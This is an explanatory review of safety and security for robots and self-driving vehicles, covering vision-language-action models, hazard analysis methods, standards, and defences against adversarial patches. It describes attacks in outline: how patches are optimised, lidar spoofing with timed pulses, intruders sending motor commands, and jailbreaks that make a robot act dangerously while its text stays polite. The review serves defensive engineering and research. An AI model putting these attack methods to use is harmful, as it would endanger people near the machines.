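# Making robots and self-driving vehicles safer: defences for perception, planning and language models, and the evidence for each

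## Parts of a robot or self-driving vehicle, and how they fail

An embodied AI system is a robot, vehicle or drone whose learned software senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. Developers train learned software on examples rather than writing a rule for every case. Self-driving taxis and many newer household and factory robots are embodied AI systems, but a welding arm that replays one fixed motion is not. The same software can control very different bodies. Google DeepMind built its Gemini Robotics 2 model for machines ranging from tabletop arms to full-body humanoids, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*.

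### From a command to a movement

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a kitchen robot told to "clear the table quickly". The robot's sensors turn physical signals into numbers. Cameras record light, and encoders in the joints measure the arm's position. Perception turns those readings into a description of the surroundings, say four plates, a wine glass near the edge and a person on the far side. The planner chooses the order of tasks (glass first, then plates) and plans a path for the gripper. A controller compares that path with the arm's measured position many times a second and computes a command for each motor. The motors move the arm, which changes the scene, and the sensors record the change.

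A self-driving car follows the same sequence with different parts. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a connected car into four layers. The first is the physical layer, which includes the cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses), satellite positioning, steering and brakes. The second is the operating system and the messaging software that carries data between programs. The third is the software for perception, prediction, planning and motion control, and the fourth is the remote services that supply maps, models and updates.

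In many newer robots, one neural network performs several of these steps. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe its three usual parts: a visual encoder that converts images into lists of numbers, a language model that combines those numbers with the instruction, and an action decoder that turns the result into robot commands. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the model as a probability distribution, π(A | I, ℓ, q), where I is the images, ℓ the instruction, q the robot's own joint readings and A a "chunk" of several future actions. The formula has no term for "glass" or "person near the table". The network may represent such things internally, but it need not pass that information to any other component.

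Some designs keep more of the old divisions. A hierarchical VLA first writes out a subtask in words, such as "pick up the glass", and passes it to a separately trained model that moves the arm, so a checker can read the subtask before the arm moves. A dual-system VLA passes only internal numbers from a slow model to a fast one. In GR00T N1, a humanoid-robot model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, the slow part runs 10 times a second and the fast part outputs 120 actions a second. The largest version of RT-2, the first VLA, produced only one to three actions a second. It ran on a cloud service, so a lost network connection could leave the robot without commands. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a VLA that runs on local devices instead.

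### Faults, mistakes and attacks

Harm can begin with a component fault, a mistake by a model that is working as built, or a deliberate attack. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites mechanical faults in the da Vinci surgical robot, some of which forced surgeons to convert to open surgery. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how mistakes by a robotaxi's software led it to drag a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planner started to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was. An attacker may use an adversarial patch, which is a printed or displayed pattern designed to make a vision model err, or sensor spoofing, which feeds a sensor a false physical signal.

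Engineers have traditionally treated accidental failures as "safety" problems and attacks as "security" problems, with separate standards and often separate staff. But the same false reading can come from a sensor fault, a perception error or an attack. For example, a lidar may report an object eight metres ahead on an empty road because its receiver has drifted out of calibration. The same report can come from a working receiver if the laser pulse bounces off a wet or polished surface and the perception model classifies the stray echo as a car. An attacker at the roadside can also produce it by using a light detector to synchronise with the lidar and firing back pulses with a chosen delay, a method that Feng and colleagues describe. In all three cases the planner receives the same entry and may brake hard for an obstacle that does not exist.

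The cause of a failure still matters when designing a defence. Independent faults seldom affect two sensors at once, so comparing the sensors catches most of them, but an attacker can try to deceive both together. A new receiver fixes drift but doesn't stop a model from mistaking reflections for cars. Some attacks bypass perception altogether. If a robot's internal network accepts messages from any program, an intruder can send a false speed command straight to the motors.

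### Why small errors grow, and why safe words can become unsafe movements

A robot's mistake changes what its camera sees next, which can lead to further mistakes. Researchers call this compounding error. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph doesn't change the next. Developers train most VLAs to reproduce the actions of people operating the robot. If the gripper then drifts two centimetres off the path that people usually took, the camera shows a view that the training examples hardly cover, so the next action is likely to be worse and the view after that even less like the training examples.

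Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in some tasks any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in operation than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the demonstrator's behaviour is smooth and predictable and the system is stable, in the sense that the effect of a push dies away exponentially fast. An error that grew by 10 per cent a step would be about 117 times as large after fifty steps. For discrete choices such as words or chess moves, earlier theory had put the growth at no worse than polynomial. The 2025 result concerns the worst case, and the same researchers found ways to avoid it, such as using demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations.

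Another workaround is to commit to several actions at a time. The model computes a chunk of actions, and the robot carries out part of it without consulting new images. Some current systems run this way for half a second to a second, so an arm moving at one metre a second covers half a metre or more before a hand on the table can affect its plan. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined whether this delay is necessary, using four simulated and two real tasks. They found that committing to several actions helps partly because it limits compounding error, but in their setting it helped more because human demonstrators rely on memory, while the usual model receives only the last image or two. When models were given a long enough history, those that took in new images most frequently performed best. Reacting quickly may therefore conflict less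 with completing the task than current practice suggests.

An instruction can be harmless as text but dangerous when a robot carries it out. Asked to clear the table quickly, a language model might answer that the robot should take the glass first, carry it to the sink and return for the plates. A text filter would pass this answer. But Ma and colleagues point out that grasping a fragile glass fast can require more acceleration than friction allows, and the glass then slips or breaks. They express the general point with an equation from control theory, s′ = f(s, a), in which the next state s′ depends on the present state s as well as the action a. Pushing a pan to the edge of the table is ordinary cleaning in an empty kitchen, but it is a hazard (a state of the machine and its surroundings that can lead to harm) when a child sits below. A check on the words alone cannot distinguish the two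 cases because the words are the same. Some jailbreaks, wordings that get a language model to do what its developers trained or told it to refuse, also make it answer politely and safely in text while the robot carries out the dangerous action.

### Where a defence can sit

In the same kitchen, before the images and command reach the model, software can check the camera picture for deceptive patterns, compare it with readings from a depth sensor, or flag the word "quickly". Developers can also train the model on demonstrations in which people slow down around glass and children, or monitor the numbers it computes internally. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes such a monitor, which intervenes before the robot moves and requires no retraining.

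A safety filter sits after the model, between the planner and the motors, and changes commands that would lead to an unsafe state, for instance by capping the arm's speed near a person. A guardrail is a separate check on a language model's inputs, plans or actions, and can come before or after the model. Protections outside the machine include a person with an emergency-stop button, a rule that keeps children out of reach, and a remote operator whom the robot calls when it cannot continue. Calling for help is one fallback, and others are slowing down, stopping and pulling over.

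A language model that reasons about the scene can recognise that bleach does not belong in a cup, but Li and colleagues estimate that such checks run about once a second. They estimate that fast filters run about 100 times a second, but these work on distances, speeds and forces and have no information about what the gripper is holding. Such a filter would let the robot carry the bleach to a child's place at the table as long as the robot didn't collide with anything.

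Developers therefore combine several defences. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes and none sufficient alone. The company's models can stop work when a person enters the robot's area, though it adds that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The comparison holds only to the extent that the safeguards fail in different situations. Three checks that each miss one hazard in ten will together miss one in a thousand if their misses are independent. But if all three rely on the same camera, and it does not show a child in the robot's path, they can all miss the child.

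### Four kinds of evidence

A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, which no amount of testing can do, but it covers no other cases. Simchowitz and colleagues' proof of exponential growth requires that the learner does not know the physics of the system and cannot practise on it. A proof that an arm never comes within 30 centimetres of a person usually assumes that perception supplies the person's position to within a stated error. If the camera misses the person, the proof no longer applies and the arm may hit them.

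Simulation allows thousands of trials, including crashes too dangerous to stage with real people, and closed-loop tests, in which the machine's actions change what it senses next. However, results from a simulated test may not carry over to the real world, or even to another simulated test. Many VLAs score above 90 per cent on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated table-top tasks, but its test scenes are nearly the same as its training scenes. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene. Most of what researchers know about VLA safety comes from simulation. Of the 17 safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues tabulate, 15 use no physical robot.

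Physical tests include real friction, lighting, sensor noise and delay. They are slow and costly, so they tend to involve few trials. If a system completes twenty trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be almost 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Researchers also choose the objects, the room and the attacks.

A record of real use includes situations that no tester thought of, such as the pedestrian under the robotaxi. But it reflects the whole operation, including permitted routes, speed limits and remote staff, so researchers can seldom credit the result to one defence. If nobody has attacked a fleet, its record does not show how well it would withstand an attack. A good record for cars on mapped streets is also not evidence that robot arms are safe in kitchens.

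### What the tests measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What the figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attacks that cause unsafe or incorrect behaviour, divided by attacks tried | Whether the machine hurt someone or merely stopped |
| False-positive rate | Harmless inputs or actions that the defence blocks, divided by all harmless ones | How many times an hour the check runs |
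| Task completion rate | Tasks finished, divided by tasks attempted | Collisions on the way to a finished task |
| Violation rate | Runs with at least one forbidden action, divided by all runs | How serious the violation was |
| Delay | Time that the defence adds before the machine can act | Rare long waits behind a short average |

None of these figures means much alone. A robot that refuses every command has violation and completion rates of zero. A check that runs ten times a second with a false positive rate of one in a thousand will wrongly interrupt the work about every 100 seconds. If a check causes a one-second delay, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in that time. A low attack success rate may only show that the attacks were weak, so adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, are a more informative test.

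### How surveys divide the field

Recent surveys organise this material differently, and the choice affects which defences look important. Xing and colleagues sort weaknesses by whether they come from outside the system (weather, attackers), inside it (worn parts, software bugs), or both, as when an intruder exploits a bug. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, sort more than 500 papers by capability. A face-recognition door lock has only perception to attack. A museum guide robot adds language and reasoning, a car adds planning, an arm adds physical contact, and a future robot might add memory and software tools. Each new ability brings new risks, and errors in inner layers such as perception spread to the outer ones. Many of the 500 papers come from general research on vision and language models, and a defence that works on stored photographs still needs testing on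 a moving camera. Feng and colleagues instead follow single failures across their four layers, for example from a poisoned training example, through an update, to a dangerous movement long afterwards.

Researchers also disagree about what mainly goes wrong. Some treat the language model as the weak part and concentrate on jailbreaks and malicious instructions. Others draw on older research into computer-controlled machinery and focus on sensors, timing and control stability. Ma and colleagues attribute a large class of failures, which they say neither approach explains, to mismatches between parts that each work correctly. The language model picks a sensible goal, the planner finds an efficient path to it and the controller follows the path accurately. But the planner receives the goal without the reasons for caution, and the controller receives the path only as positions, so later parts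 cannot recover the missing information.

The argument is persuasive about the mechanism but weaker on the word "mainly", because its benchmark results and worked examples do not show what share of real accidents each cause accounts for. The intruder who sends a speed command straight to the motors needs only an unprotected network, not a mismatch. The robotaxi case fits more than one account. It was a perception mistake, but also a mismatch, because pulling over is normally a sensible fallback and became harmful only in combination with a wrong description of the scene. An engineer who treats it as a perception mistake will try to improve perception, while one who treats it as a mismatch will also forbid the car to move after a collision until something other than the perception software has confirmed that nobody is underneath.

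## Deciding which harms the defences must prevent

Developers begin with a hazard assessment, because a hazard they miss will probably get neither a defence nor a test. Engineers can prevent a car from moving after a collision, for example, only if someone has thought of that situation in advance. In the assessment, developers describe where and how the machine will operate, list and rate its hazards, work out who might attack it and what they could reach, and turn each serious hazard into a testable requirement.

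### Describing the machine and its surroundings

One invented example is a hospital delivery robot that moves at up to 1.5 metres a second, detects people with a camera and a lidar, and takes spoken requests through a language model. It carries meals, linen and medicines along ward corridors, day and night. It meets patients using walking frames, children, and staff running with beds. Anyone in the corridor can talk to it, and it receives its map and delivery list over the hospital's wireless network.

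The description also has to cover what people will do against the instructions. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended use that results from predictable human behaviour. A child riding on the robot would be an example.

### Rating hazards by severity, exposure and controllability

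Carmakers use a method called hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA, which is part of the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. Engineers pick a malfunction, such as a motor that drives the car forward unasked, and combine it with a driving situation. They then give the combination three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in that situation. E4 means roughly a tenth of its operating time or more.
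- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects whether the driver or the other people involved could avoid the harm. C3 means that fewer than nine in ten could.

A lookup table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how strict the development and testing must be. If no rating is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same result as the table. A sum of 10 means level D, the strictest, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower sums, ordinary quality management is enough.

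In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a car slowing from 40 kilometres an hour at a junction when its motor pushes it forward, with someone crossing 33 metres ahead. Safety engineers rated this S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and, because the driver still had room to brake, C1 for controllability, which gives level B. A language model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but chose C3, which raised the result to level D. One misjudged rating can therefore change the whole development effort. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to brake, so a developer can seldom justify C1.

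ISO 26262 does not cover hospital robots, but the same three questions are useful there. If a patient with a walking frame steps out of a doorway in front of the robot, severity is high because a broken hip can kill an elderly person. Exposure is high because the robot passes doorways all day, and controllability is low because the patient cannot jump aside.

HARA needs some adapting for machines that take instructions in words. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) describes a HARA of SimLingo, a driving model that accepts instructions from its user. The researchers added "safe events" to the usual malfunctions, to trace the effects of harmless instructions in each driving situation.

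### Looking for unsafe commands with STPA

Like most older methods, HARA starts from a malfunction in the machine. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component can fail and the consequences of each failure. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that these methods miss accidents in which every component works as designed.

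The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as one example of this. The sensors on its legs produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew that unfolding legs produce false signals, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats safety as a matter of control. For the hospital robot it would go as follows:

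1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured patient, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back. A nurse instructs the language model, which passes a destination to the planner, which directs the wheels. Each controller acts on a "process model", its current picture of the situation, which may be wrong.
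3. For each command, they look for the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. They ask why each unsafe command might occur, write a constraint to prevent it, and repeat the analysis if the design changes.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives four possibilities to consider in the third step. Applied to the robot's "stop" command, they produce these cases:

- Not given: the robot keeps moving with a patient inside its stopping distance.
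- Given, but harmful: the robot stops in a fire door during an evacuation.
- Given at the wrong time: a half-second delay lets the robot travel another 0.75 metres.
- Given for the wrong duration: the robot stops for a patient who falls, then drives on because the patient is now lying below the lidar's beam.

The San Francisco robotaxi's attempt to pull over fits the second case.

### What comparisons of the methods have found

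Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons carry more weight. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students analysed software-controlled systems. Those using STPA scored 12 per cent higher on effectiveness than those using FMEA and 21 per cent higher than those using fault trees. But they also took longer, by an average of 22 minutes compared with FMEA and 28 minutes compared with fault trees. The results support the claim about thoroughness but contradict the one about cost, at least for beginners. Teikari's review for the Finnish research centre VTT also found that STPA had revealed faults that older methods missed, though only in some systems.

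More recent studies use language models for part of the analysis. Wu and colleagues tested nine models on hazard assessments from the car industry, all concerning unwanted drive force. The models were good at identifying who was at risk but poor at rating the risk. On ASIL ratings, the best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. A few hand-written rules scored 0.171, which beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

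Asking the models for step-by-step reasoning made the most dangerous kind of error more common. They wrongly dismissed 41.0 per cent of hazards at levels A to C as ordinary quality matters, up from 14.9 per cent without it.

Results for STPA look better, but the task was easier. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy when language models completed parts of analyses that engineers had built. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command, so the model cannot skip one unnoticed. With models from five vendors, it listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. A long list may still omit an important hazard, and the tool can only create entries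 for controllers and commands that the model included in the control structure. Tetteh and colleagues also warn that tools without safeguards cite standards that do not exist. For now, the evidence favours using language models to suggest hazards and leaving the ratings to engineers.

### Describing the attackers

Exposure ratings are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker can create a rare situation on purpose. Car-security engineers therefore use a separate threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to rate how much damage an attack would do and how feasible it is, given the time, skill, equipment and access it needs. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) cites earlier work that applied TARA to self-driving perception, including attacks on traffic signs.

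The developer can use the four layers that Feng and colleagues describe for connected machines as a checklist of what an attacker can reach. In the hospital, a visitor with a printer and some tape can change what the camera records. An intruder on the wireless network may reach the robot's internal messages, and a dishonest supplier could tamper with an update. Anyone within earshot can try to manipulate the language model through speech. The developer may reasonably leave out some attackers, such as a person who shoves the robot at someone, but should record that decision so that an assessor can challenge it.

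### Removing hazards, then guarding, then warning

The Machinery Regulation sets an order of priority for protective measures. Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards or minimise them through the design itself, then protect people from the risks they cannot eliminate, and finally inform users of the risks that remain. Elimination comes first because a removed hazard cannot hurt anyone if a sensor fails, while a guard has to work every time. Warnings come last because they only help people who can notice, understand and act on them, which a blind patient could not do with a flashing light on the robot.

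Designing the robot to slow down near doorways removes most of the doorway hazard without any improvement in perception. Its stopping distance is d = vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its braking rate. If it takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres to stop from its full speed of 1.5 metres a second, but only about 0.23 metres from 0.5 metres a second.

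A requirement also has to be specific enough to fail. Tetteh and colleagues quote "the system should be safe" as a constraint that nobody can test. The developer of the hospital robot might write these instead:

| Hazard | Attacker | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot passes a doorway too fast to stop for someone stepping out | None needed | Speed of at most 0.5 m/s within 2 m of a doorway, and a stop within 0.25 m of travel | Push a dummy out of doorways and measure speed and stopping distance |
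| The robot fails to detect a person ahead | A visitor with a printed pattern, or with a laser aimed at the lidar | The robot stops before contact even if the camera or the lidar gives false readings | 299 approaches to standing, sitting and lying dummies, deceiving each sensor in turn, with no contact |
| Medicine reaches the wrong person | Anyone within earshot who persuades the language model | The drawer opens only for the right staff badge, and the language model has no command to unlock it | Inspect the software connections, then have testers who know the design try to talk it open |
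| A stopped robot blocks an evacuation | A network intruder who sends false stop commands | One member of staff can push the robot clear within ten seconds, even without power | Cut power and network at the narrowest points of the route and time the push |

The medicine requirement combines removal (no unlock command) with a guard (the badge). The evacuation requirement exists because a rule against ever stopping in a fire door would conflict with the requirement to avoid contact, since the robot must sometimes stop for a person there. Completing all 299 approaches without contact would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true failure rate is below 1 per cent, but only for conditions like those in the trials, and an attacker will look for different conditions.

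### Standards and laws in December 2026

ISO, the international standards body, publishes standards that are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

| Standard or law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Risk assessment and safety functions for industrial robots and their workplaces, including limits on contact force and separation, and security where it affects safety | Published in two parts in 2025 |
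| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that stay upright by balancing actively | In preparation |
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in a road vehicle's electronics and software | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles without any fault, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian in low sun | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles, including training data and checks after release | Published in 2024 as a provisional specification |
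| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU, excluding road vehicles | Applies from 20 January 2027; the 2006 Machinery Directive applies until then |

Balancing robots need their own standard because cutting the power, the usual emergency measure, makes a humanoid fall over. Koetsier reported in October 2026 that standards for humanoids working without fences were far from ready (*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). China's industry ministry has proposed writing at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

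The hospital robot has wheels and does not work in industry, so neither ISO robot standard in the table was written for it. The Machinery Regulation will apply, however, and requires its control system to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space and keep records of its safety-related decisions for a year. If machine learning with such behaviour performs a safety function, an outside body must take part in the assessment. The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a network that stops learning before sale would count.

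A second change came in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Writing for European trade unions, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves a gap. Manufacturers may use AI Act standards in the meantime, but standards cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements still apply in full. These include some rules for learning machines, so the gap is narrower than the unions suggest, but they contain no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data.

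The July law also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks; assisting users is not enough. Under this definition, the hospital robot's person detector performs a safety function, but its language model probably does not. The language model could still send medicine to the wrong bed, and a developer who analyses only the components the law counts as safety components would miss that hazard.

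### What compliance shows

Compliance shows that a manufacturer followed a recognised procedure and kept records, and in some cases that an outside body checked the work. The hazard list may still be incomplete or the ratings wrong. When pairs of safety engineers independently reviewed the assessments that Wu and colleagues used, they agreed on about 90 per cent of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

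Compliance also does not establish how often a learned system will make a mistake. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware faults. The strictest is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. It sets no target for how often a neural network may overlook a pedestrian, so the developer must propose one and defend it in the safety case, the structured argument that the machine is safe enough to release. The hospital robot could also meet every requirement in its table and still catch a patient's drip line in its wheels, because nobody listed that hazard.

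## Protecting camera images from deceptive patterns

The hospital robot must stop before contact even if a visitor has put up a printed pattern that deceives its camera. Developers can train the vision model on deceptive patterns, or find and erase the patterns before the model receives the image. They can also arrange the computation so that a patch of limited size provably cannot change the result.

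### How an attacker makes a patch

An adversarial patch usually starts as random coloured dots. A program pastes it into many images, calculates how each pixel of the patch should change to increase the vision model's error, makes those changes in small steps and repeats this thousands of times. The formula for pasting is

x ⊕ δ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where x is the image, δ the patch, and m a map with a 1 at every pixel under the patch and a 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The attacker can choose any colours inside the patch but cannot change anything outside it.

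A printed patch also has to work from different angles and distances, so the program varies these while optimising the patch. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, for example, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) rotated their patches by up to 30 degrees and changed their size by up to 10 per cent.

A hiding attack makes a detector miss a real object, such as a stop sign, while an appearing attack makes it report an object that isn't there. The attacker doesn't always need a copy of the target model, because a patch optimised against a public model sometimes works on others. Legible words that mislead a language model are a different problem and call for checks on the robot's plans.

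### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers to the attacked images. For patches, the usual formula is

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_δ L( f_θ(x ⊕ δ), y ) ]

Here f_θ is the model with adjustable parameters θ, y is the correct answer for image x, and L measures the error. In the inner part, max_δ, the attacker looks for the patch that causes the largest error. In the outer part, the developer chooses parameters that keep the average error, E, low despite such patches. In practice, training alternates between improving the patch for a few steps and improving the model.

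Nobody can reliably find the worst possible patch for a large network, so the model trains on the worst patches that a short search finds. A patch from a longer search, or a different type of patch, may still fool it. Each step of the search also needs another pass through the network, which slows training.

The model usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images as well. A network that relies on one small, informative part of a scene can be very accurate until somebody covers that part, and adversarial training pushes it towards evidence that is harder to cover but less reliable. In Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, a simulated robot arm failed on average 1.6 percentage points more often on clean images after this kind of training. Its failure rate rose by 5.3 points on one group of tasks and fell by 4.1 on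 another. Zhang and colleagues measured a lower failure rate for the undefended model, and against their baseline the average increase would be about 3.6 points.

Many robots share a few publicly available image encoders, so a weakness in one encoder, or a repair to it, spreads to every system built on it. Li and colleagues, in their survey of embodied AI, describe one such repair, the adversarial training of a widely used encoder called CLIP. However, four of the sixteen "adversarial defences" for vision in their table are mainly methods for clearing fog or haze from images.

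### Finding and removing patches

A patch remover works on the image before the main model receives it, so the developer doesn't have to retrain that model. The remover marks the pixels that it classifies as a patch and paints over them, often simply in black. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested nine such removers and two certified defences on the detection of people. The removers find patches in several ways:

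- Some use a second network that has learned from examples to outline patches (SAC, NAPGuard), or a general-purpose network for outlining objects (PAD).
- Others look for a property that patches tend to have, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels (LGS) or unusually disordered detail (Jedi).
- A third approach uses a network that has learned what normal images look like, and marks the regions that do not fit (NutNet, DIFFender).

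Zheng and colleagues tested defences against 94 patches, optimised against eleven detectors. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as the detector finds more of the people in an image and reports fewer who are not there. Attacks meant to hide people from the detector reduced the average score to 31. The defences NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each raised it to about 76.

NutNet took about 71 milliseconds to process an image, and PAD took about 30 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about one metre while NutNet processed an image, and more than 400 metres while PAD did.

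Among the patch removers, NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, but NutNet stopped more attacks. Developers should therefore measure whether the detector still finds the person rather than how accurately the remover outlines the patch.

Most removers did badly against patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon. These patches were weaker attacks, leaving the detector's score above 70 even without a remover, but several removers barely improved on that. The usual explanation was that natural-looking patches have less fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference and concluded that the removers had trained on too narrow a range of patches. Retraining three of them on a broader collection raised their scores by 15 points on average. SAC's score against one type of patch missing from the new training set rose from 4 to 71, but another remover gained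 only four points on the same type.

The team also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone, at up to nine metres and in five levels of light. The patches became less effective with distance. The removers did worst when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on, which is how a robot would approach a poster at the end of a corridor. PAD did worse than several rivals on these photographs because it mistook people for patches. This kind of false positive is particularly bad for a mobile robot, because the defence then paints over the person the robot needs to avoid.

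Adaptive attacks defeated several removers. SAC failed easily, and an attacker can get past LGS by making the patch smoother. PAD and DIFFender held up better. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's complexity and DIFFender's randomness, which make it hard to calculate how the patch should change. This protection may not last, because another attacker may find a way to do the calculation or a method that does not need it. There is better reason to expect Jedi and a similar remover called Zmask to keep working, because a patch that avoids the properties they look for also loses much of its strength. However, these two were among the least effective removers against ordinary patches.

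### Proofs that a patch cannot change the answer

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size, whatever its colours or position, can change the answer for a given image. One way to get such a proof is to cover parts of the image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser, a masking method from 2022, to German traffic signs.

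Their patches are squares covering 2.4 per cent of the image, or about 12 centimetres across on a 75-centimetre sign that fills the frame. In an image 32 pixels wide, the patch is 5 pixels wide. The defence uses 36 masks in a six-by-six grid, each 9 pixels wide and starting 5 pixels after its neighbour. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. The defence then works as follows:

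1. It applies each mask separately and classifies the 36 resulting images. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each image whose answer differs from the most common one and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If the answer stays the same every time, the defence returns it.
3. If no minority answer survives, the defence returns the most common answer.

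The proof requires the classifier to be right on the clean image under each of the 36 masks and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. Suppose this holds for a 30 speed limit sign, and an attacker adds a patch to make it read as 80. One of the masks covers the patch, which makes the masked image identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier outputs "30". At least one of the 36 outputs is therefore "30", and if all 36 agree, they must all be "30".

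If the answers disagree and most are wrong, the image whose mask covers the patch is in the minority. Its answer stays "30" whichever second mask is added, because the patch is already hidden, so the defence returns "30". A wrong minority answer fails this test, because one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the answer to "30". If "30" is the most common answer, every minority answer is wrong and fails the test, so the defence returns "30".

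The condition is hard to meet on traffic signs, because a single mask can hide the digit that distinguishes a 30 from an 80. With ResNet-50, a standard image network, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8 per cent of 2,000 test images. They then trained the network on images covered by pairs of the same masks, mostly placed near the centre, which raised the figure to 60.0 per cent.

Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.2 per cent for the normally trained network without any defence to 93.7 per cent for the new network with the masking defence. The defence has to run the network at least 36 times for each image, and up to 666 times when the answers differ.

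The other 40 per cent of images lack a proof but are not necessarily vulnerable. With real adversarial patches, the defended network was right 85.7 per cent of the time. But Saxena and colleagues optimised those patches against the undefended network, so accuracy under the best possible attack lies between 60.0 and 85.7 per cent. It is also unclear how a network tells a 30 from an 80 with most of the digits covered. If it relies on the background or other features of these photographs, the result may not hold on other roads.

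Another way to obtain a proof is to restrict each part of the network to a small window of the image, called its receptive field, so that a patch can affect only the windows it touches. If the patch is p pixels wide, the windows are r pixels wide and their starting points are s pixels apart, the patch touches at most (p + r − 1)/s windows in each direction, rounded up. For example, a 5-pixel patch touches at most three 9-pixel windows across and three down, or nine in total, if the windows start 5 pixels apart.

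Suppose 100 windows vote on the sign, 60 for "30" and 35 for "80". An attacker who controls nine windows can at best change this to 51 against 44, so "30" still wins. The proof holds whenever the lead is more than twice the number of windows the patch can touch. Saxena and colleagues point out that this approach restricts the choice of network, whereas masking works with any classifier. Voting also tends to reduce accuracy, because no window contains the whole sign.

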